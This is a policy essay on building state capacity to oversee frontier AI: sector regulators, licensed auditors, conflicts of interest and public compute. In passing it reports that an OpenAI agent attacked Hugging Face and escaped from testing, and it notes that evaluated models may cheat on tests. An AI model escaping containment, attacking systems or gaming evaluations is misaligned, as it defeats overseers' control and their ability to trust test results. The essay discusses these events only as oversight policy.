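Critics of this approach usually object that frontier models do not belong to a single sector. The same chatbot can give medical, financial and legal advice, but its developer is not a hospital, a bank or a law firm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) warned that the country's scattered regulators left significant gaps. Andrew Breeze, an Ofcom director, acknowledged at the February hearing that the regulator's online safety powers did not clearly cover some chatbots and image generators.

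Finance has the same problem. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords pressed the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on whether its remit should cover platforms such as ChatGPT (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*). A chatbot asked which insurance to buy may give advice very like a regulated firm's. Even if the FCA takes responsibility for that advice, it has no reason to examine what the same model says about medicines.

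Sector rules also tend to apply to the organisation that uses a model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised powerful developers' freedom to pass liability to customers, who often have fewer resources and are poorly placed to prevent harm.

The regulators have several replies. Breeze compared AI to general-purpose technologies like electricity, which governments have usually regulated according to their effects in each sector. Stephenson pointed out that AI includes technologies as different as facial recognition cameras and chatbots, and wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly before doing anything else. Breeze was open to a coordinating body if it left matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. Regulators can also act together when a product falls within more than one of their remits. On 16 November 2026 the DRCF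 (2026), a forum of four regulators, published a letter to ministers that set out what the four expected of companies selling personal AI agents.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, found medicines a closer comparison than electricity. Drug companies also do great good and can do great damage, and no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. She asked whether any of the three regulators at the hearing could refuse approval for a new AI product. Neither the EHRC nor the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can, and Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that Ofcom can't either. In its September report, the committee agreed with her and called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

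The replies are convincing for products with an identifiable use, and the child benefit case suggests that a central AI regulator would still need help from people who know each service. They do not work for dangers that appear before a model has users. For example, no sector regulator would have had reason to watch the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face. A country that relied on sector regulators would also need someone to examine models at that stage.

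### Small teams and a common pool

Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, and their expertise varies greatly. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. In July 2026 Ofcom's *Staff in data science and data analytics roles*, a reply to a freedom of information request, gave a figure of 27. That request asked about staff with "data" in their job title, so the figure does not contradict Breeze's, but it shows how much the count depends on who qualifies as an expert. Breeze's count includes people who work on broadcasting, telecoms and online safety as well as AI.

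The EHRC is much worse off. Its budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a cut of 35 per cent over ten years, while it has taken on new duties such as reporting on gender pay gaps. She expected only a small increase for the next financial year. The ICO will soon be able to require technical reports from companies and compel witnesses to answer questions, but these powers are of little use without staff who can understand the reports, and the ICO has to divide its staff across the whole economy.

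*AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, found that the UK's main digital regulators had begun work on AI agents, while others had been slower to take account of developments in AI. In 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance, after MPs had criticised regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026).

In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, the resulting report, found that the regulators shared four obstacles: too few skills, too little money, poor coordination and trouble keeping talented staff. Existing forums covered only some regulators and lacked steady funding. The report proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, a shared pool of specialists and tools at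 a politically independent research institution.

The hub would have trained regulators' staff, built software for regulators to share, looked for gaps between their remits and tracked how companies were using AI. Regulators would have joined voluntarily and kept their own powers. A small regulator that needed a machine learning specialist for three months could have borrowed one instead of trying to hire someone permanently. The hub would also have helped regulators use AI in their own work, which might have let a small team check more companies.

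The AI Standards Hub, a British body that supports work on AI standards, said the proposal influenced the government's thinking. In 2024 ministers offered regulators £10 million to develop research and practical tools. Divided equally among 13 regulators, that would be less than £800,000 each. The Hub thought they needed considerably more.

The existing body closest to the Turing proposal is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Ofcom, the ICO and the competition regulator founded it in 2020, and the FCA joined later. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* describes how the four regulators pool resources to coordinate digital regulation. They ran a pilot service that gave informal advice to companies whose products fell within more than one regulator's remit. The DRCF reported in its review that the pilot had helped its members understand new technologies and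 build their capacity for further work. The forum plans to develop specialist skills across the four regulators in 2026/27.

This cooperation is useful, but the forum remains voluntary, and most of the 13 regulators do not belong to it. Advising start-ups is also very different from testing a frontier model, which requires a large computing budget and access that developers may not want to give to 13 separate bodies. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that there was still no single body coordinating AI regulation.

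A well-funded hub could solve much of the staffing problem and let sector regulators concentrate on what they know best. But it would need its own specialists, computing power and relationships with developers, and would soon resemble the central body that supporters of existing institutions hoped to avoid. Since UK AISI already has most of these things, it may be cheaper to let regulators draw on its staff, as Ofcom has begun to do.

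## Licensed auditors and outside researchers

A government that cannot hire enough specialists could license private organisations to test models, with developers paying for the work. Two of the three proposals for an American regulator rely on such bodies, known as *independent verification organisations*.

Pay is one reason to use private auditors. The US centre had about $15 million to spend in 2026, Transformer reported, and federal pay scales limit the salaries it can offer. An auditor that charges developers could pay salaries closer to those developers offer, and could hire more people as its work grew, without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, calls private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

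Supporters also expect competition to improve the tests. In *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, King prefers licensing to writing detailed technical standards into law, because best practice keeps changing. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, agrees. Under its preferred system, several organisations would refine their own methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any whose work failed in practice.

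Higher pay does not create more experts, at least in the short run. Reuel, Soder and colleagues found that qualified auditors were scarce too, so a new auditing firm would probably recruit from the developers and from public bodies like UK AISI. The public would gain if the firm hired people who would otherwise have worked for a developer, but not if it drained staff from the state's own laboratories.

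### Regulatory markets

The idea goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper on government monitoring. Their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a system in which governments set the results they want and license private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. AI developers must buy services from one of these regulators but can choose which.

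Suppose a government decided that no AI product may raise a novice's chance of carrying out a serious cyberattack above a certain level. One private regulator might run trials with novices, as RAND did. Another might have AI agents attempt the attacks, and a third might monitor how customers use the product. Developers would compare the price and efficiency of the three services. The government would already have set the required level of safety, so the regulators would not compete over how much to demand.

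Hadfield and Clark's later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), would let private regulators, with the government's authorisation, impose requirements on their clients and collect fines from them. The American proposals of 2026 are more modest, and their auditors would mostly report and recommend.

The model works best when a government can count the results. If chatbots sometimes recommended the wrong dose of a medicine, officials could sample the answers and see which private auditor's clients made the most mistakes. Catastrophes are too rare to compare auditors this way, because even a careless auditor's clients might go ten years without one. The government would then have to judge the auditors' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped the auditors would provide.

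### How licensing would work

The most detailed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its July text, which Trahan has since revised without dropping the verification organisations, sets out this procedure:

1. Congress sets the standard. Developers must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill's definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
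2. An organisation applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for a licence. It describes its tests, its staff's qualifications and its plan for keeping its methods up to date. The Under Secretary has to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
3. The largest developers each hire a licensed organisation. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must give the auditors unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
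4. At least every six months, the auditors send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about their recommendations, and the auditors then have seven days to judge whether that is enough.
5. If the auditors find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model.
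6. The government checks the auditors. It can order a new assessment to see whether it confirms their findings, and it must revoke their licence if they lose their independence or their methods become obsolete.

Several of these details address problems that have already occurred. The assessments cover models that a company uses only internally, so auditors could have examined OpenAI's controls before its agent escaped from testing. Auditors must also correct an earlier finding within seven days if new evidence overturns it. A fixed six-month cycle would have been too slow to respond to a finding like RAND's on novice attackers.

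Auditors can examine only what a developer has recorded. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the bill a meaningful step but warned that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. If a company keeps no log of what an agent did during testing, an auditor who arrives four months later has to rely on employees' memories.

The bill also protects licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor who had followed the government's rules could not be guilty of it. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt any firm that had assessed the model, and few firms might enter the market. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases for creating verifiers who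 are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But with lawsuits largely ruled out, that accountability depends on the government's willingness to revoke a licence.

### Audits without a duty to act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, it borrowed its central idea from SB 315, a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed that required independent audits of developers. The federal draft would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the US centre would have received their auditors' reports.

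That draft let developers reject their auditors' advice, which is defensible. Auditors make mistakes, and an unelected private firm should not have the last word on whether another company can sell its product. Ignoring a warning could still have had consequences. State attorneys general could have asked for the reports, and the draft left product liability claims in place, so a court might eventually have asked why the company did nothing. But these consequences would mostly have come after someone had been hurt.

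The July bill puts more pressure on developers. A company that doesn't answer its auditors can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of their report. The penalties do not apply to a company that answers on time but rejects a recommendation. Unless the danger is imminent, the most likely result of a rejection is an unfavourable opinion on file with the government.

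On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed dates with the administration in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

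These deadlines are in an awkward order, because the auditors will be hired a month before the standards are due. The standards are also internal to each company, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its own rules without finding out whether the rules were any good. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which could fix the dates but would not by itself improve the standards.

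Two weeks before the signing, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits and binding government safety standards. The accord does not provide for such audits or standards.

### The lesson of credit ratings

Under both the FRONTIER Act and the accord, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who finds serious problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, had the same incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis.

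Until about 1970, investors paid credit rating agencies for ratings. Over the next few years, the agencies began charging bond issuers instead. By the 2000s, a bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a security could show it to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. American regulators used ratings from officially recognised agencies to decide how much capital financial firms had to hold, which meant that many investors needed a security to have a good rating even if they doubted the rating.

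The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 the rating agency Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. Competition between rating agencies had not protected investors, because the agencies were competing for business from the securities' sellers.

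Official recognition did not protect them either. In 2006 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, more power to supervise the agencies but barred it from regulating their methods. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires the Under Secretary to approve an auditor's methods before granting a licence. This difference is important only if the Under Secretary's staff can recognise a bad method.

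AI auditors differ from rating agencies in other ways too. A poor rating could stop a sale, but a poor audit under the July bill would not normally stop a release, so a developer has less to gain from a flattering auditor. The government also receives each report at the same time as the developer. But an AI auditor might have only two or three customers, where a rating agency had many, and could hardly afford to lose one. Mortgage defaults also exposed the bad ratings within a few years, whereas a bad AI audit might go unnoticed until the catastrophe it should have helped prevent.

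### Separating the choice from the payment

Some remedies address auditors' conflicts of interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects private oversight bodies to need staff from the AI industry, some of whom may own shares in the companies they examine. It suggests requiring them to sell those shares, barring people who recently worked in the industry from the bodies' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. A strict cap would also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work.

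The FRONTIER Act has rules of this kind, but its firmest ones apply to a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its published safety plan. For that audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The bill lets the Under Secretary set the conflict-of-interest rules for the more demanding six-monthly assessments. It also sets no limit on how often a developer can change auditors.

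*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, 28 September 2026), proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers would pay fees to help finance the auditors, but the clearinghouse, rather than the developer, would choose the auditor for each company. An auditor who reported a serious flaw would then have less reason to fear losing work.

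| Scheme | Who approves auditors | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer | The developer |
| White House accord | No approval process announced | The developer | The developer |
| Clearinghouse proposal | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees |

Garcia and Siegel Singh see a particular need for private auditors because, in their view, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who wanted to help or punish a developer could try to influence which auditor that developer got. The assignments would be safer if the clearinghouse chose at random among qualified auditors or published its reasons for each choice.

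A second difficulty is that the fees would be opt-in. The developer with the most to hide would have the least reason to join, unless a law required it or large customers refused to buy from companies that stayed out. Finance also offers a discouraging precedent. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, so that sellers could no longer shop for a good rating, but the final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC did not adopt the plan. Companies that benefit from choosing their examiner will probably defend that right, and AI developers are already trying to shape the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

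### Nonprofit evaluators and universities

Researchers who take no fee from a developer do not have to worry about renewing a contract. They can also study questions no company would pay to have answered and publish results a client would want to keep quiet.

A study of facial analysis software shows how much outside researchers can achieve without a licence or a contract. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the tests for a paper published in 2019, all three companies had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of about 31 and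 23 per cent for that group. The comparison suggests that publicity helped cause the improvement.

That approach works only if outsiders can use the product and measure the fault from its answers. Nobody outside OpenAI could have studied its escaped agent that way. Large tests also cost money. RAND, a nonprofit, ran its trial of novice attackers because UK AISI commissioned it, so the government had to know which question was worth paying for.

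Licensed auditors could give some of these researchers access to unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act allows a verification organisation to subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, but the organisation remains responsible for the whole report. A university laboratory with expertise in biological weapons could run only the biology tests. However, it would have to accept the same confidentiality rules as the auditor, and might lose the freedom to publish that makes academic work useful. It would be sensible for some researchers to work under contract while others remain free to test released models and criticise the published audits.

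### Checking the checkers

A government that licenses auditors still needs its own technical staff. To approve a plan under the FRONTIER Act, officials have to decide whether the tests in it would reveal a dangerous capability. They also have to notice when progress has made those tests obsolete, which requires following the research almost as closely as the auditors do. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on licences, but an official still has to decide what to do when the experts disagree.

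Inspection is harder than licensing. An inspector would have to check an auditor's results for known faults, such as a small token budget or a model that cheated, and might then have to repeat part of the test. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order a licensed organisation to repeat an assessment, but if every licensed organisation used the same flawed method, the second report would contain the same mistake.

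The sponsors' budget gives an idea of the cost. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* would have authorised $100 million a year for the US centre from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its 2026 funding. The centre could also have charged fees to auditors and large developers, and paid critical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Part of the money was for standards and the centre's own testing, so the figure covers more than licensing. Still, the sponsors of private verification thought the public body overseeing it should be much larger and better paid than the existing one.

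Because there are so few frontier developers, the government might have to inspect almost as many competing auditors as there are developers. It would need fewer testers than if it did all the work itself, but it would still need people who can run the tests.

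## Does a country need a leading AI industry to oversee AI?

A state needs people who understand frontier models, whether it tests the models itself or licenses others to do so, and many of the best experts work for the companies that build them. One view is that this expertise develops only around frontier developers, so a country without such companies will always depend on other people's judgement. The opposing view is that testing a model is a different skill from building one, so a state can learn to test models without a large AI industry, which may even make oversight harder by hiring the state's experts.

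The first view rests on knowledge that people pick up at work. Someone who has helped to train a frontier model has seen which shortcuts models learn, and how much better they perform once a skilled person sets up the task. Outsiders have few ways to learn this. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counted 95 notable models in 2025, and the developers of 80 of them released no training code. UK AISI acquired this knowledge by recruiting people who had it. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, within 81 days of its founding it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories.

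Supporters of the second view can point to good tests by organisations that have never trained a frontier model. RAND, for example, ran the trial of novice attackers. Singapore has no frontier developer, but the Centre for Future Generations reported in 2024 that Singapore's institute had already red-teamed a frontier model, or deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses.

Both views may be partly right. A state may need to recruit people who have worked in a frontier AI industry, but that industry may not have to be inside its own borders.

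### Where the models, machines and researchers are

Frontier development is concentrated in two countries. Stanford HAI counts models by country using a list from the research group Epoch AI, which selects them for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. In 2025 the United States produced 50 of the listed models, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK produced one each. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. The British figure depends on whether one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company, as British.

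AI researchers are spread more widely. The table uses Stanford HAI's figures, which exclude China, for people who have published AI research, datasets or models. The last column shows their net movement into or out of each country, as a 12-month average.

| Country | Notable models, 2025 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Net movement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 220,520 | 64.8 | +26.0 |
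| India | None listed | 50,460 | Not listed | −16.9 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 34,370 | 49.6 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 1 | 31,450 | 76.2 | −7.1 |
| France | 1 | 18,820 | 27.5 | +0.1 |
| Australia | None listed | 14,540 | 53.4 | −1.8 |
| Singapore | None listed | 6,610 | 109.5 | −2.6 |

A country can have many AI specialists even if it has produced few or no notable models. Singapore and Canada, for example, have more AI researchers per head than the United States. But many AI specialists work on medical AI or computer vision, and would need retraining before they could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

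National AI strategies are even more widespread. Stanford HAI found that emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024. But it counted published documents and did not assess whether governments had carried them out, and a government can publish a strategy without employing anyone who can run an evaluation.

### From universities to companies

Universities were once an obvious place for governments to find independent AI experts. Until the early 2000s, universities and companies had fairly equal shares of AI research. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson showed in *Science* that the balance had shifted towards companies. Eastwood summarises their main findings in *Study*. About 70 per cent of people with AI doctorates took jobs in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. Companies' hiring of AI researchers had risen eightfold since 2006, while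 the number of university research staff had barely changed. Companies also produced the largest model of the year 96 per cent of the time.

Thompson contrasted AI with drug development, where universities can afford to look for new biological targets and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies. Researchers cannot divide the work on a large AI model in the same way, because each new function has to be built on top of the whole model. This affects oversight because, as Thompson pointed out, one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two, and few universities have the resources to do this.

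Companies' lead in building models has since become almost total. In 2025, they produced 87 of the 95 notable models, and universities produced one on their own. But universities still publish most AI research. According to Stanford HAI, they accounted for 68.1 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and companies for 11.5 per cent. Even in research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies.

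Companies also contributed to fewer of each year's 100 most-cited AI publications, down from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Academic work may have improved, or companies may now be keeping their best results secret. If secrecy is the main reason, a government that relies on the published literature will know less about frontier models each year, however many papers its universities produce.

The change also affects whom legislators hear from. Stanford HAI found that companies supplied 13 per cent of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017 and 37 per cent in 2025, the largest share of any group. Academics' share fell to 15 per cent over the same period. A leading industry can therefore give a legislature plenty of expert advice, much of it from people with a stake in the outcome.

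### Talent flows and Europe's preparedness

Europe trains many AI researchers but has struggled to keep the best. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) cites 2022 figures in which most of the world's top AI researchers worked for American organisations, while continental Europe and the UK had about 8 per cent each. The EU had fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineer vacancy, so a public evaluator there has to compete for staff with companies that cannot fill their own posts.

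The flow to the United States has since slowed sharply. On Stanford HAI's measure, the country's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, and the number arriving dropped by 80 per cent in the last year. Germany still had a small net loss, while Spain and Denmark had small net gains. The slowdown does not bring back researchers who left earlier, and the figures do not show whether the people moving are the ones an evaluator would most want. Movement in both directions has declined in most places, which makes it harder for any country to fill a gap by recruiting abroad.

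RAND Europe first published the study by Negele and colleagues in December 2025, and they reissued it in May 2026. They concluded that Europe was not well prepared for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The best European models were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, and the EU had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, against about 75 per cent for the United States and 14 per cent for China. They warn that the computing figures come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines.

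They also judged continental Europe weak in what they call strategic awareness, a government's ability to follow and understand frontier AI, but thought this easier to fix than the shortage of computing power. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of political will to bring existing experts into government, rather than a lack of experts. They estimated that at least 300 people worked on AI policy and strategic awareness in UK AISI and the ministry it then belonged to. The EU AI Office covered a larger territory and had far more legal power, but its starting budget was less than half of UK AISI's.

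This is good evidence that a state can improve its oversight capacity faster than it can build an industry. It is weaker evidence that industry doesn't matter, because the study's model of success is Britain, which has DeepMind. The study also found that many of the German scientists best suited to oversight work were in Silicon Valley or at other countries' institutes, so Germany would have to persuade some of them to return. The research ended in November 2025, before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers and before Germany decided to set up its own institute.

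### Public computers for researchers

Governments have tried to reduce universities' dependence on companies by giving researchers computing power. Most researchers start with very little. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time (the chips that do most AI work), and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for renting computers over the internet.

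The American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers access to computers, data and models from public bodies and more than 25 private partners. By September 2026 it had supported over 800 projects, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent. The NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre (Bruch, 2026), which will coordinate partners and support users.

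Britain's AI Research Resource has two main machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the UK government. The University of Cambridge announced a £36 million investment to make its part of the resource six times more powerful by spring 2026. The government has promised £1 billion to expand the whole resource at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

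EU member states and the Commission buy supercomputers together through a body called EuroHPC. According to Stanford HAI, the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely because of such joint programmes. North America had 41 and China had 85. These counts don't reflect the machines' size. The EU also plans several much larger "AI gigafactories", with €20 billion of investment.

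A rough calculation shows how far such machines are from frontier scale. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, and Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can realistically sustain 400 trillion operations a second during training.

| Resource | Size | How far it would go towards 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| A typical academic's access | 4 chips | Enough after about 200 years |
| One company's gift to NAIRR | 1 million chip-hours | About a seventh of the total |
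| Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips | Enough after about 53 days with no other users |

The gift came from Voltage Park, a company that rents out AI chips, and the NSF meant many projects to share it. Isambard-AI could in principle train a model above the EU threshold, but this would take nearly two months, during which hundreds of other researchers couldn't use the computer. Reaching 10²⁶ operations on it, the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would take about a year and a half.

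Isambard-AI also has only about 0.03 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI put at 17.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At this rate it would grow twentyfold in two and a half years, so Britain's planned expansion may not increase its public researchers' share.

Much oversight work needs far less than a leading AI industry. Closed models run on the developer's computers, and researchers who test them pay for what they use. The agent that solved all of RAND's hacking challenges cost less than 20 dollars to run. Open-weight models are harder to test because the tester has to supply the machine. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, while four H100 chips have 320 gigabytes in total. A typical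 academic could not load such a model, but it would fit on a national computer. Public machines are also large enough for experiments on how training makes smaller models deceptive or unsafe, although the results may not hold for frontier models.

The source of computing power can matter as much as the amount. NAIRR's private partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia (Government Executive, 2026), so a researcher might use a developer's donation to study that developer's models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that public-interest researchers need enough computing power to test claims "without dependence on the firms being evaluated", but not an unlimited amount. By that standard, a smaller public computer may be more useful than a larger donated one.

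Access within academia is uneven too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* found that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of users of the national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. If NAIRR follows the same pattern, it will mostly help institutions that already have the most equipment, and do little to widen the pool of researchers a state evaluator can recruit from.

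### The United States and Britain compared

Comparing the United States and Britain comes close to a natural experiment. They announced their AI safety institutes at the same time and gave neither regulatory powers, but the United States had far more AI developers and more than six times as many AI researchers. If oversight capacity came mainly from industry, the American institute should have moved ahead of the British one.

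A leading AI industry is not enough to give a country a strong public evaluator. The United States has the leading industry, but the British institute has done better than its American counterpart, at least in public. Other countries use the British institute's testing software, and the institute still publishes results about named models, which the American centre stopped doing in June. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations in 2024 that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work.

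Britain's success does not show that a country can oversee AI without a leading AI industry, because Britain drew on the American industry as well as on DeepMind at home. Its institute recruited from frontier developers, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) described offices like the institute's in San Francisco as a way for institutes to reach cities with many AI specialists. A country with fewer links to Silicon Valley might find it much harder to do the same.

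The two countries also differ in several other ways, any of which could explain the gap without reference to industry. Britain started several months earlier and spent more, with strong support from its prime minister. The United States changed president in 2025, and the new administration gave its centre a different purpose. The comparison also doesn't show whether companies drew staff away from the American centre, since its small budget would have limited hiring even without competition from them.

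The comparison may also understate American capacity. The NSA and the nuclear laboratories test models in secret, so outsiders cannot compare their work with UK AISI's. Having developers at home also gives the American government influence that skill alone cannot provide. UK AISI has better-known scientists, but in September a White House request was enough to interrupt its access to new models, and Britain could not have done the same to the Americans.

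### Relying on others, or specialising

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and will not get one soon. Their cheapest option is to rely on tests done elsewhere. If UK AISI finds that a model can break into a well-defended network, the result also holds in Kenya, which gains little by paying to repeat the test. But a country that relies on others has no say in what they test or publish. Businesses abroad that used the American centre's reports lost them in June without any decision by their own governments.

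A dependent country may have something to bargain with. Negele and colleagues point to ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and to the EU's market of about 440 million people. Europe could in theory offer access to either in return for access to frontier models, but ASML depends on American technology, member states mostly decide their own export controls, and Europe relies on the United States for its security. Most smaller countries have less leverage than this.

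A small country can instead specialise in tests that others are unlikely to run. On 25 November 2025, Australia announced an institute with A$29.9 million in funding. Its job advertisements covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, influence on public opinion and wider systemic risks. The personal technology blog hey.paris called this remit very broad for the money. It argued that Australia would usually be testing models after their worldwide release, and needed a niche. It suggested subjects such as how well the models used in Australian public services handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules.

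That advice is sensible, because foreign institutes don't have much reason to study those questions, and studying them doesn't require access to an unreleased model. Australia also has the researchers. It contributed to 14 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, more than the UK's 9, although it had contributed to only 2 the year before. A narrow institute would still need some general expertise to judge whether British or American findings apply to the systems Australians use.

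Singapore has gone further with this approach. Its institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which began in 2022 with a grant of S$50 million. One of the institute's specialities is testing complete AI systems. A bank's chatbot, for instance, combines a model with the bank's instructions, customer records and software tools, and may fail in ways that the model alone would not. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Singaporean institute's guidance on building realistic test environments and combining automatic scoring with human judgement. Every country that imports models needs such tests, and the businesses that use the models can provide much of the access the tests require. The Centre for Future Generations noted as a drawback that the institute had to balance safety against promoting innovation and the use of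 AI.

India has more AI authors and inventors than any country in Stanford HAI's data except the United States, and in 2024 it produced a slightly larger share of AI publications than the United States. But South Asia had only two state-backed AI supercomputers in 2025. India also had the largest net loss of researchers of any country in Stanford HAI's data, although Stanford HAI sees it moving from exporting talent towards attracting it. Computing power and secure posts for evaluators would probably do more for oversight in India than training more graduates who then leave. India's many languages would also make it a good place to study whether safeguards that work in English fail in other languages.

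### Pooling through the international network

Countries can also share the work. In 2024 CSIS, an American think tank, argued that a network of institutes could achieve economies of scale by dividing up research instead of repeating it. It warned that cooperation takes up the time of a small number of experts, and advised the members to agree on clear goals and deadlines. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members included Kenya but not Italy or Germany, which had signed its founding statement in Seoul. India was still not a member in July 2026.

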